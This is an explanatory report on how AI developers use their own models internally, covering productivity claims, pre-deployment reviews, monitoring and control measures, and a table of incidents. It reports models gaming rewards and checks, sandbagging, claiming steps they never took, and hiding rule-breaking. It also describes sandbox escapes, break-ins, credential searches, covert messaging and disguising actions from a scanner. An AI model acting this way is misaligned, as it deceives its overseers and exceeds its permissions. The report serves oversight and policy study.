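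Meta encouraged staff to try its unreleased agent, Hatch, but did not require them to use it. By early September 2026 they had had access for several weeks. Some liked it, but others were wary because of the keystroke programme or feared layoffs if Hatch worked well. Gizmodo cited a Reuters report that Meta had planned to cut up to 60% of its staff in some areas, but dropped the plan because of faults in the AI software meant to replace them. On 8 September Meta launched a personal agent called Muse (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). Muse may be Hatch under a new name, in which case staff had it for only a few weeks before the public did.

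Hatch uses more tokens than ordinary chatbots and coding tools. If Meta had offered it in the spring, engineers would have had a strong reason to use it regardless of its faults, because they thought token counts affected their ratings. An employer's encouragement always carries some pressure, but by September Meta had told engineers that their usage would not count against them.

Requiring staff to use AI matters for internal governance because staff are among the first to discover a new tool's faults. If they can stop using it, a fall in use is a warning. A mandate hides that warning, since people may keep the tool running while doing their work another way. It also brings in people who would otherwise have waited, including some who can't tell when an agent has made a mistake. An employee who thinks an agent has too much access to company systems may have to choose between using it and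 getting a worse performance review.

Measuring use can still make a company safer. Shopify cuts off an employee's access when their spending jumps within a day, until the employee confirms that the jump was deliberate. The company has caught runaway agents and faults in its own systems this way. Meta was building a central dashboard with automatic alerts for unusual spending, which could catch the same problems. Such alerts work better when heavy use is rare enough to look suspicious, so a ranking that rewards heavy use makes runaway agents harder to spot.

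Amazon's October memo tried to protect the right to object. It said that an engineer who finds that AI doesn't help with a task should document the reasons and tell a manager, and that Amazon would treat this as "a finding rather than a failing". Such reports could give a developer the kind of criticism it needs from its staff. But the same memo described people who weren't adopting AI as falling behind, and Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive* quotes the company as certain that AI "will be at the center of software engineering practice". An engineer worried about the next round of layoffs may decide it is safer to keep quiet.

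## How much of the developers' own work do models do, and how much faster does it go?

Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributed to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026. A month earlier, Anthropic judged that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Both can be true because research involves much more than writing code, and engineers now produce a lot of code that nobody would have written by hand.

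Most of the detailed figures come from Anthropic. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies.

| Measure | Anthropic's figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged lines that Claude wrote | More than 80% | May 2026 |
| Share of code contributions that Claude wrote | More than 90% | September 2026 |
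| Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Code contributed per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | More than 45 times | Third quarter of 2026 |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude led | About 26% | August 2026 |
| Staff estimates of their own output, compared with no AI | 1.5 times, then 2, then about 4 | August 2025, February 2026, March 2026 |
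| The company's judgement of its research speed, compared with no AI | Significantly faster, but less than 2 times | August 2026 |

### What counts as code written by AI?

In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In April 2025 he put the share at well over 30%, but described it as code in which people had accepted AI suggestions, which could include changes that a person mostly wrote. Meta's 93%, from September 2026, is a still looser measure because it includes any code change that an agent helped with.

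Anthropic's May figure of 80% is more clearly defined. In its June essay on AI building itself, the company said it counted the lines merged into its production code and identified which ones Claude had written. Before Claude Code launched in February 2025, Claude's share was in the low single digits. Anthropic considers the 80% conservative because its records miss some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes code that other software generated automatically. Its leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code. Dario Amodei's January figure of roughly 90% and the company's lower figure for May could therefore both have been right.

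Anthropic published a higher figure in the securities filing for its share sale. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), an AI-generated summary on a Chinese financial site, reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of "contributions" in September. A contribution could be a line, a file or a set of changes, so part of the rise from 80% may reflect a different way of counting. The filing is still the stronger source because it is a legal document. When the June figures came out, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* noted that they were unaudited and that Anthropic had filed to go public only days before.

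LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) claims in its headline that Claude now writes 90% of Claude's code, but the filing's figure is for Anthropic's codebase. A model consists mostly of numbers that the training process sets automatically, not code that people or Claude write.

### Code merged per engineer

The number of lines of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic called this increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, because it doesn't account for the quality of the code.

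The filing's figure for the third quarter is more than 45 times the 2024 level. If both figures use the same measure, output per engineer grew more than fivefold from one quarter to the next. This is possible, since engineers had stronger models and were running more agents at once. But the June figure described a typical engineer, while the filing's figure appears to be an average, which a few people running very large numbers of agents could raise a lot.

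Such growth also changes the meaning of the code share. If an engineer writes as much by hand as in 2024 and Claude writes 44 times that amount, the hand-written part falls to about 2% of the total, although Claude has not replaced any of the engineer's work. A share of 90% or even 98% therefore doesn't establish on its own that engineers write less by hand. Anthropic's engineers do write much less by hand than they used to, and one told the company in May that they had written no code for about five months.

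So it matters what the extra code is for. Redwood Research guessed that if AI writes 90% of the code, engineers are probably less than twice as productive, because AI lets people "cheaply generate lots of very low value code". Counting only merged code excludes some of this, such as failed experiments, but still includes nice-to-have tools and non-urgent fixes.

In one of Anthropic's own examples, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors in the company's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Customers benefited, but Anthropic would never have assigned someone to the job for four years, so the fixes didn't save the company four years of planned work.

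The volume of code has also jumped outside the AI companies. GitHub recorded about a billion commits, or saved sets of changes, in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, roughly 14 times the earlier rate. The world's programmers probably did not become 14 times as productive.

According to Anthropic, many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though not all of them agreed. Usage rankings at some other companies led staff to waste tokens, but Anthropic says it does not reward people for the number of lines they produce.

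### How did Anthropic arrive at 26%?

In September 2026 Anthropic tried to measure work in general instead of code. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed regular figures on how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude then rated the tasks on Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

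At the second-highest level, AI "leads" a task, meaning it can do most of the work from a general instruction while people only supervise. Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. It did none of the work fully autonomously. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may exaggerate how suddenly Claude improved, because the scale is divided into steps. If Claude was already doing a large part of many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have moved many of them from "collaborates" to "leads" at about the same time. The February figure doesn't mean that Claude was contributing almost nothing.

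The judge was also a Claude model, and it worked from records that staff had written for other purposes. Staff may mention in a Slack thread that Claude wrote an analysis but leave out the two days a researcher spent deciding what to analyse. The share of work Claude does also does not measure speed, since a task that Claude leads could take as long as before, with a person waiting for the result.

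In May 2026 Claude succeeded in 76% of Claude Code sessions on the most open-ended problems, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counted as a success if Claude clearly completed the task without needing corrections, and the judge was again a Claude model. Unless the judge was too strict, staff still had to correct or finish something in about a quarter of these sessions.

### How much faster do staff think they are?

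In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They reported using Claude in 59% of their work and being 50% more productive on average. They recalled using it in 28% of their work a year earlier, with a 20% productivity gain. About one in seven believed Claude had more than doubled their productivity, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work.

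Most of the reported gain was in increased output rather than time saved. On tasks such as debugging, people spent slightly less time and produced a lot more. Some spent more time, often because they had to clean up or understand Claude's code. Staff also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it.

Anthropic found rough support for these answers in its records, which showed that engineers merged 67% more pull requests per day after adopting Claude Code. This count is better evidence than memory, but it measures only output, and using an agent may lead people to split the same work into more pull requests.

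People can misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on open-source projects they knew well, with AI tools randomly allowed or banned for each task. Afterwards they believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools were from early 2025, so the measured slowdown is out of date. In another trial, which METR started that August, returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, although both margins of error included no effect. METR thought the real gains were probably larger, because many programmers didn't submit tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

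Anthropic answered that the conditions that slowed METR's programmers, such as large, complex code and a lot of unwritten knowledge, matched the tasks its own staff kept for themselves. Its engineers might therefore be better at choosing what to delegate. This is a good reason to expect a real gain at Anthropic but a weaker reason to trust its size, because choosing tasks well doesn't make someone better at estimating how long they would have taken without help.

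The survey in the February 2026 Risk Report was much smaller. Anthropic asked 16 technical staff about Opus 4.6. Their estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or twice the output. Anthropic deliberately included people in infrastructure and maintenance as well as research, and noted that earlier surveys of its heaviest users had given higher numbers. None of the 16 thought the model would probably be able to replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the surrounding tools.

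METR objected that this survey had too few respondents and that its questions were too coarse. That objection became harder to dismiss two months later, when Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reported a similar survey of 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of such work. Anthropic had not discussed the question with respondents, but suspected that doing so would lower these numbers, as it had with the previous model. If a short conversation changes people's answers, they probably did not all understand the question the same way.

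Anthropic replied that its conclusion didn't depend on the survey. The company relied mainly on its daily use of the model and on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees its policy on catastrophic risk. It described this judgement as informed but admitted that the basis for it was hard to show to outsiders. This partly addresses METR's complaint about the survey, but it means the conclusion rests mainly on evidence that outsiders can't examine, rather than on weak evidence that was published.

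In March 2026 the company polled a larger group, 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The system card gives a similar figure for the geometric mean, an average suited to multiples (the geometric mean of two and eight is four). The answers varied widely. In June Anthropic wrote that the true gain had probably been somewhat lower, citing METR's research on overestimates and the possibility that respondents had not thought carefully about the question.

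### Why can a large share give only a small speed-up?

Suppose a project takes ten hours and AI can do half of it eight times as fast. That half now takes about 38 minutes, but the other half still takes five hours. The project takes a little over five and a half hours, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast.

In general, if a share *p* of the working time goes *s* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by:

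speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The untouched part of the work sets a limit that no amount of extra speed elsewhere can overcome:

| Share of working time that AI speeds up | That part goes twice as fast | 8 times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 75% | 1.6 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 4.7 | 10.0 |

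In the formula, *p* is a share of the time the work took without AI, which can be very different from a share of the code. If a researcher used to spend 30% of the week writing code and Claude now writes 90% of that code instantly, *p* is only 27%, and the researcher gets about 1.4 times as much done.

The formula helps check staff estimates. For the 2025 survey, a gain of 50% with Claude involved in 59% of the work implies that the assisted part went about 2.3 times as fast, which is believable. A fourfold gain, like the one staff reported for Mythos Preview, would require the model to assist with work that used to take up at least three-quarters of people's working time, even if it did its part instantly.

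The formula assumes that people do the same tasks as before, one after another, which is a simplification. A researcher who attends a meeting while several agents work can gain more than the formula predicts. New delays may also appear. Anthropic found that as Claude wrote more code, human review became the bottleneck, and that its staff were producing far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue.

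### What would a fourfold gain mean?

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what the fourfold figure referred to. "Productivity" has at least four possible meanings here:

- how much faster the staff would have to work, at everything from coding to meetings, to get as much done without AI;
- how many times larger the workforce would have to be without AI;
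- how much longer last week's tasks would have taken without AI;
- what share of the work AI does.

A company would much rather have staff who work four times as fast than four times as many staff, because a larger staff needs more coordination. Measuring the speedup on last week's tasks favors AI, because people choose tasks that suit their tools. If staff spent the week on small repairs that Claude does in minutes, AI could seem to have made them far more productive, even if they would have worked on something more important without it.

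Redwood used the first meaning and put the true figure at about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone, but stressed that these were rough guesses. It also believed that well-informed Anthropic employees would choose a number closer to 1.5 than to 4. These guesses have even less published evidence behind them than the poll, but the objection to the poll doesn't depend on them, because Anthropic published a dramatic number about an unreleased model without including the question it asked.

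Anthropic's June essay gave part of that missing information. The poll question covered the kinds of projects people "would have been working on regardless", which excludes projects they took on only because AI reduced the effort required, but not extra low-value work within existing projects.

Even a true fourfold gain for staff would not make AI progress four times as fast, since researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Redwood modelled research speed with a formula that economists often use for production:

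research speed = (labour speed)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

If people work four times as fast with the same computing power, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood estimates that research accounts for two-thirds of AI progress. The other third comes from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. If people instead work 1.55 times as fast, which is Redwood's own estimate, the same calculation gives only about 1.2.

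The result depends heavily on the exponents. Redwood considered it somewhat plausible that the exponent on labour was as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7. A fourfold gain would then speed up progress by about 1.3 to 2.1 times.

Anthropic had also concluded that a fourfold gain for staff would less than double the pace of progress. The two disagreed more about how large a gain would double it. Anthropic estimated about fortyfold, roughly ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood estimated about 5.3-fold, and understood that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave about eightfold. If Redwood's calculation is right, a genuine fourfold gain would already bring Anthropic close to doubling its pace. Anthropic had not published the model behind its much higher estimate.

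### Is research at Anthropic going twice as fast?

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the doubling is a warning sign that AI may have begun to accelerate its own development. The policy applies to the part of any acceleration that comes from AI, not the part that comes from hiring more people or buying more chips.

Anthropic looked for acceleration in the general capability index it uses to compare models. Scores rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as before, depending on where the company divided the two periods. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the advances behind this increase and concluded that they had made them without much help from AI, though the increase alone could mean that the threshold had already been crossed. It gave more detail to outside reviewers than to the public because the advances were commercially sensitive.

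Anthropic also argued that any AI contribution to building Mythos Preview would have come from earlier models. Redwood replied that this would be a reason for more concern, because if weaker models had already sped up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up more.

The company's experience in the first weeks with Mythos Preview is more persuasive. Staff claimed several times that the model had independently produced a major research contribution. When Anthropic investigated, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic checked only the enthusiastic reports, so it might have missed contributions that nobody noticed, but the result suggests that first impressions of these models tend to be too favorable.

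By August 2026, Anthropic was less sure that AI had only a small effect on the speed of its research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic judged in that month's Risk Report that AI was making its internal research significantly faster, though not twice as fast. The same report described Claude as writing a "large majority" of the code merged into production.

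A total speed-up of less than two fits the other figures better than the fourfold estimate does. IT之家 reports that AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work in August. If that work had taken 90% of people's time without AI, a total speed-up of less than two would mean that AI made it less than 2.25 times as fast on average. That is an ordinary gain for a good assistant that people still have to direct and check. The doubling would also be close, since the total speed-up would reach 2.5 if AI made the same work three times as fast.

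The August judgement described the company's position in mid-July, before most of the quarter in which code output reached 45 times the 2024 level. METR made its own assessment in October, with extensive access to the company. Anthropic allowed it to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even the researchers at both organisations who could see it were still very uncertain about it.

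## What has to happen before staff may use a new model?

A new model can speed up a company's research only once staff can use it, so developers have a reason to give them access quickly. Until February 2026, Anthropic gave staff access as soon as tests run during training suggested that a version was ready. It then delayed access to Claude Mythos Preview for a 24-hour review. In November 2026, OpenAI set out a rule requiring frontier models to pass a safety review before staff use them for everyday work. Google DeepMind and Meta have described this step in less detail. In July 2025, xAI told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, that it had no formal risk management requirements for internal use.

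### Anthropic's 24-hour review

Some checks take place before there is a model to use. Anthropic examines the tasks it will train a model on for ways the model could earn a reward by cheating. For Mythos Preview, it found and fixed many such faults but missed others, and it has not measured how well this screening works. It also looked for tasks that might reward a model for gaining power or resources, and found none that scored highly.

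Anthropic had put earlier models straight into staff tools, including Claude Code's auto mode, in which the agent can work without a person approving each step. Mythos Preview improved so much during training that Anthropic added another check to reduce the risk of a misaligned model acting against the company from inside its systems.

For 24 hours, Anthropic kept the first usable version out of Claude Code and its other internal agent tools, and only a small group of testers had access. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model as it works) ran about a dozen kinds of test at the same time. Anthropic named these:

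| Test | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Automated behavioural audit | Put the model in many invented situations and look for bad behaviour |
| The same audit with the model's awareness of testing suppressed | Find out whether it behaves worse when it doesn't suspect a test |
| Evading safeguards | Measure its ability to get around the measures meant to control it |
| Sandbagging | Find out whether it deliberately does badly on tests of dangerous abilities |
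| Reasoning in a single pass | Measure how much it can work out without writing its reasoning down |
| Replay of a week of real staff requests to coding agents | See how it handles ordinary work |
| Review of recent training | Look for bad behaviour during reinforcement learning |
| Attacks by security specialists | See whether it would steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) or the company's root cryptographic keys |

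The team combined the results into one recommendation, and Anthropic's research leaders reviewed it before allowing the model into agent tools.

The team recommended going ahead. It had found no sign of consistent goals that conflicted with Anthropic's, and the model refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure. In one test, the model received malicious instructions and told the user about them instead of obeying.

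Anthropic approved Mythos Preview despite other, less reassuring results, so a model did not have to be free of problems to pass the review. Mythos Preview was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. It sometimes claimed to have carried out steps that it had not, and in difficult mathematics it knowingly submitted wrong proofs.

### What did the review miss?

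The most worrying behaviour appeared only after staff had the model. Staff saw a few dozen significant incidents, and Anthropic admitted that it had not known how risky the early versions were when it first gave them access.

Anthropic later concluded that the review had not tested the model hard enough in long agent sessions, where the company expected the most serious problems. Long sessions are difficult to simulate convincingly with the automated auditor. The short deadline also encouraged testers to concentrate on the most obvious failures, and they had not rehearsed their tests on an earlier version.

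Rare behaviour is particularly hard to find in a day. If a model misbehaves in a share *p* of its sessions, the chance of seeing this at least once in *n* sessions is:

chance = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

According to Anthropic, early versions of Mythos Preview knowingly broke a rule and then tried to hide it in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. At a rate of one in 100,000, testers who checked 10,000 interactions would have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one case, and they would need to check about 300,000 for a 95% chance. Anthropic's whole alignment assessment of the model, which ran throughout post-training, produced tens or hundreds of thousands of targeted test transcripts. A test designed to provoke bad behaviour can improve these odds, but only if the testers already know which behaviour to provoke.

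A longer review would give testers more sessions, but not the variety of work that a whole company gives a model. Letting more people join the review would add variety but also expose the company to the risk the review was meant to control. OpenAI faced the same problem in July 2026, after pausing staff access to a model built for long tasks. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a company should begin with limited use and be ready to withdraw the model.

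Anthropic also kept changing Mythos Preview after the review, partly in response to the incidents, so the review's findings about the first version may not apply to the versions that staff used later.

The review was still useful, because a model that readily stole cryptographic keys would probably have failed it. Anthropic said it would repeat the review for future models, with rehearsals and more tests inside the agent tools that staff use.

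### OpenAI's reviews between stages

Under the November rules from OpenAI, a safety review has to assess both the model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to internal deployment, and again before external deployment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises what changes at each stage:

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
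|---|---|---|
| Research | They train, test and use it in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for everyday work, outside that isolation | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers use it | Alignment, automatic filters and investigation of misuse |

OpenAI trains its frontier models without internet access because it believes developers can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. Research models may not have finished their safety training, and they carry out huge numbers of actions that no person checks. Researchers may also run them at a much larger scale than customers do. OpenAI gave the example of the 10,000 agents it combined to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

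The risk changes greatly once staff can use a model, because it can then reach the internet and OpenAI's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. A harmful action could directly affect the systems the company uses to build and run its models.

Before that move, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easy it is to monitor. A model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of staff work with Codex to see how the new model tends to behave.

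Anthropic also used replays, which let a company test a model on real work without giving it real access. But replays are an imperfect substitute. When OpenAI replayed sessions in which its long-running model had misbehaved, it warned that the model might not repeat the misbehavior, partly because of chance and partly because the company could not rebuild the original environment exactly.

OpenAI has also started work on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI wrote that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as an aspiration and was still writing a framework for them.

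日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is too weak. But a company still working out what makes a good safety case has a lot of freedom to decide that its evidence is sufficient.

### Why the 2025 rule was not enough

In 2025 OpenAI's extra safeguards depended on how dangerous a model was. In a survey that year, the Future of Life Institute asked what safety testing the company required before many teams could use a new model for normal work. OpenAI answered that models at the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework, or forecast to reach it, would need additional safeguards during development, whether or not it ever released them. It had no such models. OpenAI gave the same answer when the institute repeated the survey late that year.

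OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that a model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and that one at Critical, the next level up, also needs them during development.

By mid-2026 OpenAI was less comfortable waiting until a model reached Critical capability. In its survey response for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), it wrote that internal use already deserves attention when a model reaches High capability in cybersecurity. It said such a model might succeed in copying itself out of the company or sabotaging research if it was inclined to do so and could work alone for long periods. OpenAI said it was speeding up work on tests, safeguards and procedures.

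OpenAI announced its first Critical model on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. The company had concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

By then the weakness of the 2025 rule was clear. A break-out from OpenAI's isolated systems in July prompted the stricter rules, but the model mainly responsible was not officially Critical, because Astra was the first to receive that label. A rule based on danger levels also fails if the company underestimates a model or assesses it too late. The November rule applies whenever someone wants to move a frontier model into everyday staff use, which is much harder to overlook.

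This approach also has a gap, because researchers can use a model heavily in the research environment without triggering the review for staff use. Safety then depends on the environment's isolation, which is why OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to break through it.

OpenAI has apparently not changed the timing of outside tests. It told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that outsiders had finished their safety tests after broad internal use began. The institute recommended assessing the risks of internal use before it begins. The November rules still list outside testing among the steps before public release, and OpenAI promises such testing only for its most capable models.

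### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has added internal deployment to its Frontier Safety Framework, the document that sets out how it manages severe risks. It told the Future of Life Institute that it had fully implemented everything required by the framework "and the risks we have detected", so a safeguard intended for a more dangerous model might not exist yet. Meta and Anthropic described their frameworks as substantially implemented, and OpenAI said it was still implementing its own. The companies were describing themselves, and a demanding framework takes longer to implement than a vague one.

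Meta's framework had become more detailed about how the company identifies risks and how they might lead to harm. But the experts who graded the companies for the institute wanted clearer thresholds and a way to audit whether Meta followed the framework. Neither Meta nor Google DeepMind is known to have published as detailed an account of a staff-access review as Anthropic has.

The evidence on xAI is older and worse. In July 2025, the only safeguard it reported for broad internal use was logging staff prompts and model responses and keeping the records for at least 30 days. It did not reply to the 2026 survey. The graders, who used evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, found no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI and no procedure connecting a dangerous test result to a deployment decision. xAI may have stricter unpublished rules, but it has given outsiders no reason to assume so.

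### Who gets access, and to which version?

Companies can give a new model to a few teams that are testing or developing it, or to many teams for normal work. Anthropic moved Mythos Preview from a small group to widespread use after one day. When OpenAI brought back the long-running model it had withdrawn, it restored only limited access at first.

Most OpenAI staff can use a new model only with restrictions. For example, they might use it through the employee version of ChatGPT, with the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that customers have.

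Some researchers need helpful-only versions of a model, which lack the usual refusals. Anthropic made one of Mythos Preview and used it in some of its tests for catastrophic risks. OpenAI must have similar versions, since it told the Future of Life Institute that outside evaluators could use a helpful-only or base model (one with no post-training).

In the late-2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked whether companies limited staff access to helpful-only models. Of the four companies surveyed besides OpenAI, two said staff had to apply with a legitimate research need and received access only for a limited time. OpenAI did not select this or any other listed safeguard and referred back to its answer about Critical models. xAI had not selected this safeguard in July either. Without a time limit, the number of employees with access to an unrestricted model would tend to grow, because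 people would keep their access after changing jobs or finishing projects.

Agents also have their own permissions. Anthropic did not let Mythos Preview manage access controls. By default, OpenAI requires staff using Codex to turn on Auto-Review, which identifies potentially dangerous actions and sends them back to the user. Claude Code's auto mode can block an action itself. Anthropic believes auto mode greatly reduces the risk of reckless actions but does not remove it.

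Auto-Review still leaves the decision with an employee who wants the job finished and may be tempted to approve whatever the agent proposes. Anthropic and OpenAI also monitor the agents their staff use.

### Which checks can stop a model?

Anthropic's 24-hour review and OpenAI's reviews between stages can both keep a model from staff, because everyday use requires prior approval. How much protection they give depends on who decides. At Anthropic, the research leaders decided, and their own teams stood to benefit from the model.

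OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends what safeguards a model needs. Under the April 2025 version of the company's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can accept or reject that advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The November rules keep the committee's oversight, but according to 日本時事新聞, the advisory group "may" examine the decisions at each stage, so it apparently doesn't have to examine them all.

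The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove leadership's power to overrule the group. Executives are responsible for the whole company and the board can hold them to account, which is a reason to leave the final decision with them. But they are also under the most pressure to keep up with competitors, and a safety group that can only advise them can't stop them from using a model against its advice. At Google DeepMind, the graders could not tell whether any internal body could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

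A company also needs to be able to stop a model after approving it. OpenAI's Control Room, a central system for managing research jobs, can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works in the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers don't each have to write a stop function into their programs. The delay comes from stored permission checks, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. For models already in use, OpenAI says it can quickly return to an earlier version worldwide or restrict a model's tools.

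Auto-Review and auto mode can interrupt individual dangerous actions, but the model remains available and may try another way to do the same thing.

Outside tests that finish after broad staff use has begun come too late to prevent early harm inside the company, although a bad result could still lead it to withdraw the model or delay its release. xAI's logs can help investigators work out what an agent did, but they can't stop the agent by themselves. If a company keeps logs for only 30 days and someone finds a fault in its code after two months, the record of how the fault got there may already be gone.

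## What has gone wrong in internal use, and how was it found?

Most of the failures developers have disclosed happened in training, or in tests of hacking ability run with some safeguards switched off, rather than while staff were using a model for everyday work. Several went unnoticed for months, and Anthropic found four of them in searches it began only after OpenAI had disclosed a failure of its own.

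The table lists the failures in the order they began. The developer runs in-house evaluations, and another organisation runs outside evaluations. Four of Anthropic's cases fall between the two because the company ran its own tests in environments that a partner had built.

| Setting | What happened | Began | Who noticed | Published | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors' feedback work | Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run | May 2025 | Anthropic | 14 August 2026 | Gap closed in April 2026; February risk rating corrected |
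| Evaluation in a partner's environment | An early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | January 2026 | Anthropic, in August | After 31 August 2026 | Much wider search of old records |
| Training | Claude Mythos Preview learned to game its rewards | February 2026 | Anthropic | 31 August 2026 | Three days of training undone |
| Staff use | Early versions of Mythos Preview acted recklessly | From 24 February 2026 | Staff and automated monitoring | April 2026 | Further changes to the model |
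| Contractors' feedback work | Contractors took an access key and used Anthropic models without permission | Spring 2026 | An outsider, who tipped off Anthropic | 14 August 2026 | Access closed the same day |
| Evaluation in a partner's environment | Three Claude models broke into three organisations' systems | April 2026 | Anthropic, on 24 July | 30 July 2026 | Hacking tests stopped, then resumed with new monitoring |
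| Staff use and in-house evaluation | OpenAI's long-running model worked around restrictions | Not disclosed | OpenAI | 20 July 2026 | Access paused, later partly restored |
| Training, then in-house evaluation | OpenAI models reached the internet and later broke into Hugging Face | May 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 16 and 21 July 2026 | Model locked away; training paused |
| Not established | OpenAI agents used a German wiki to exchange messages | By June 2026 | Outside researchers documented it | Weeks after OpenAI knew | Work on rules for disclosure |
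| In-house automated task | Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip | 18 July 2026 | Anthropic | 9 October 2026 | No live internet in internal evaluations |
| Outside evaluation | Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions online | Not disclosed | UK AI Security Institute | 4 August 2026 | Stricter terms for Anthropic's testers |
| Outside evaluation | A Meta model in development broke into an outside system | Not disclosed | Not established | Early August 2026 | Not established |
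| Training | An OpenAI model reached a public chatbot | 20 September 2026 | OpenAI | By 27 September 2026 | Training paused until 1 October |

### Staff use

The few dozen serious incidents with early versions of Mythos Preview are the clearest case of trouble in ordinary work. In some, the model searched for user credentials it had not been given. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of part of the model's system card, reports that Anthropic's automated monitoring found the model getting around a restriction in fewer than one in 10,000 responses and moving data without permission in fewer than one in 500,000. The first rate could still mean up to 100 cases in a million responses, and these figures exclude anything the monitoring did not detect.

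OpenAI had similar trouble with the long-running model that disproved the unit distance conjecture. In one in-house test, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then posted them publicly on GitHub, where the test's standard instructions said to put them. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but others competing on the same public benchmark had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited the method, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

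On another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When a scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was doing and told the user so. Safeguards that judged one action at a time were poorly suited to catching this, because each step could look acceptable on its own. OpenAI built a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it.

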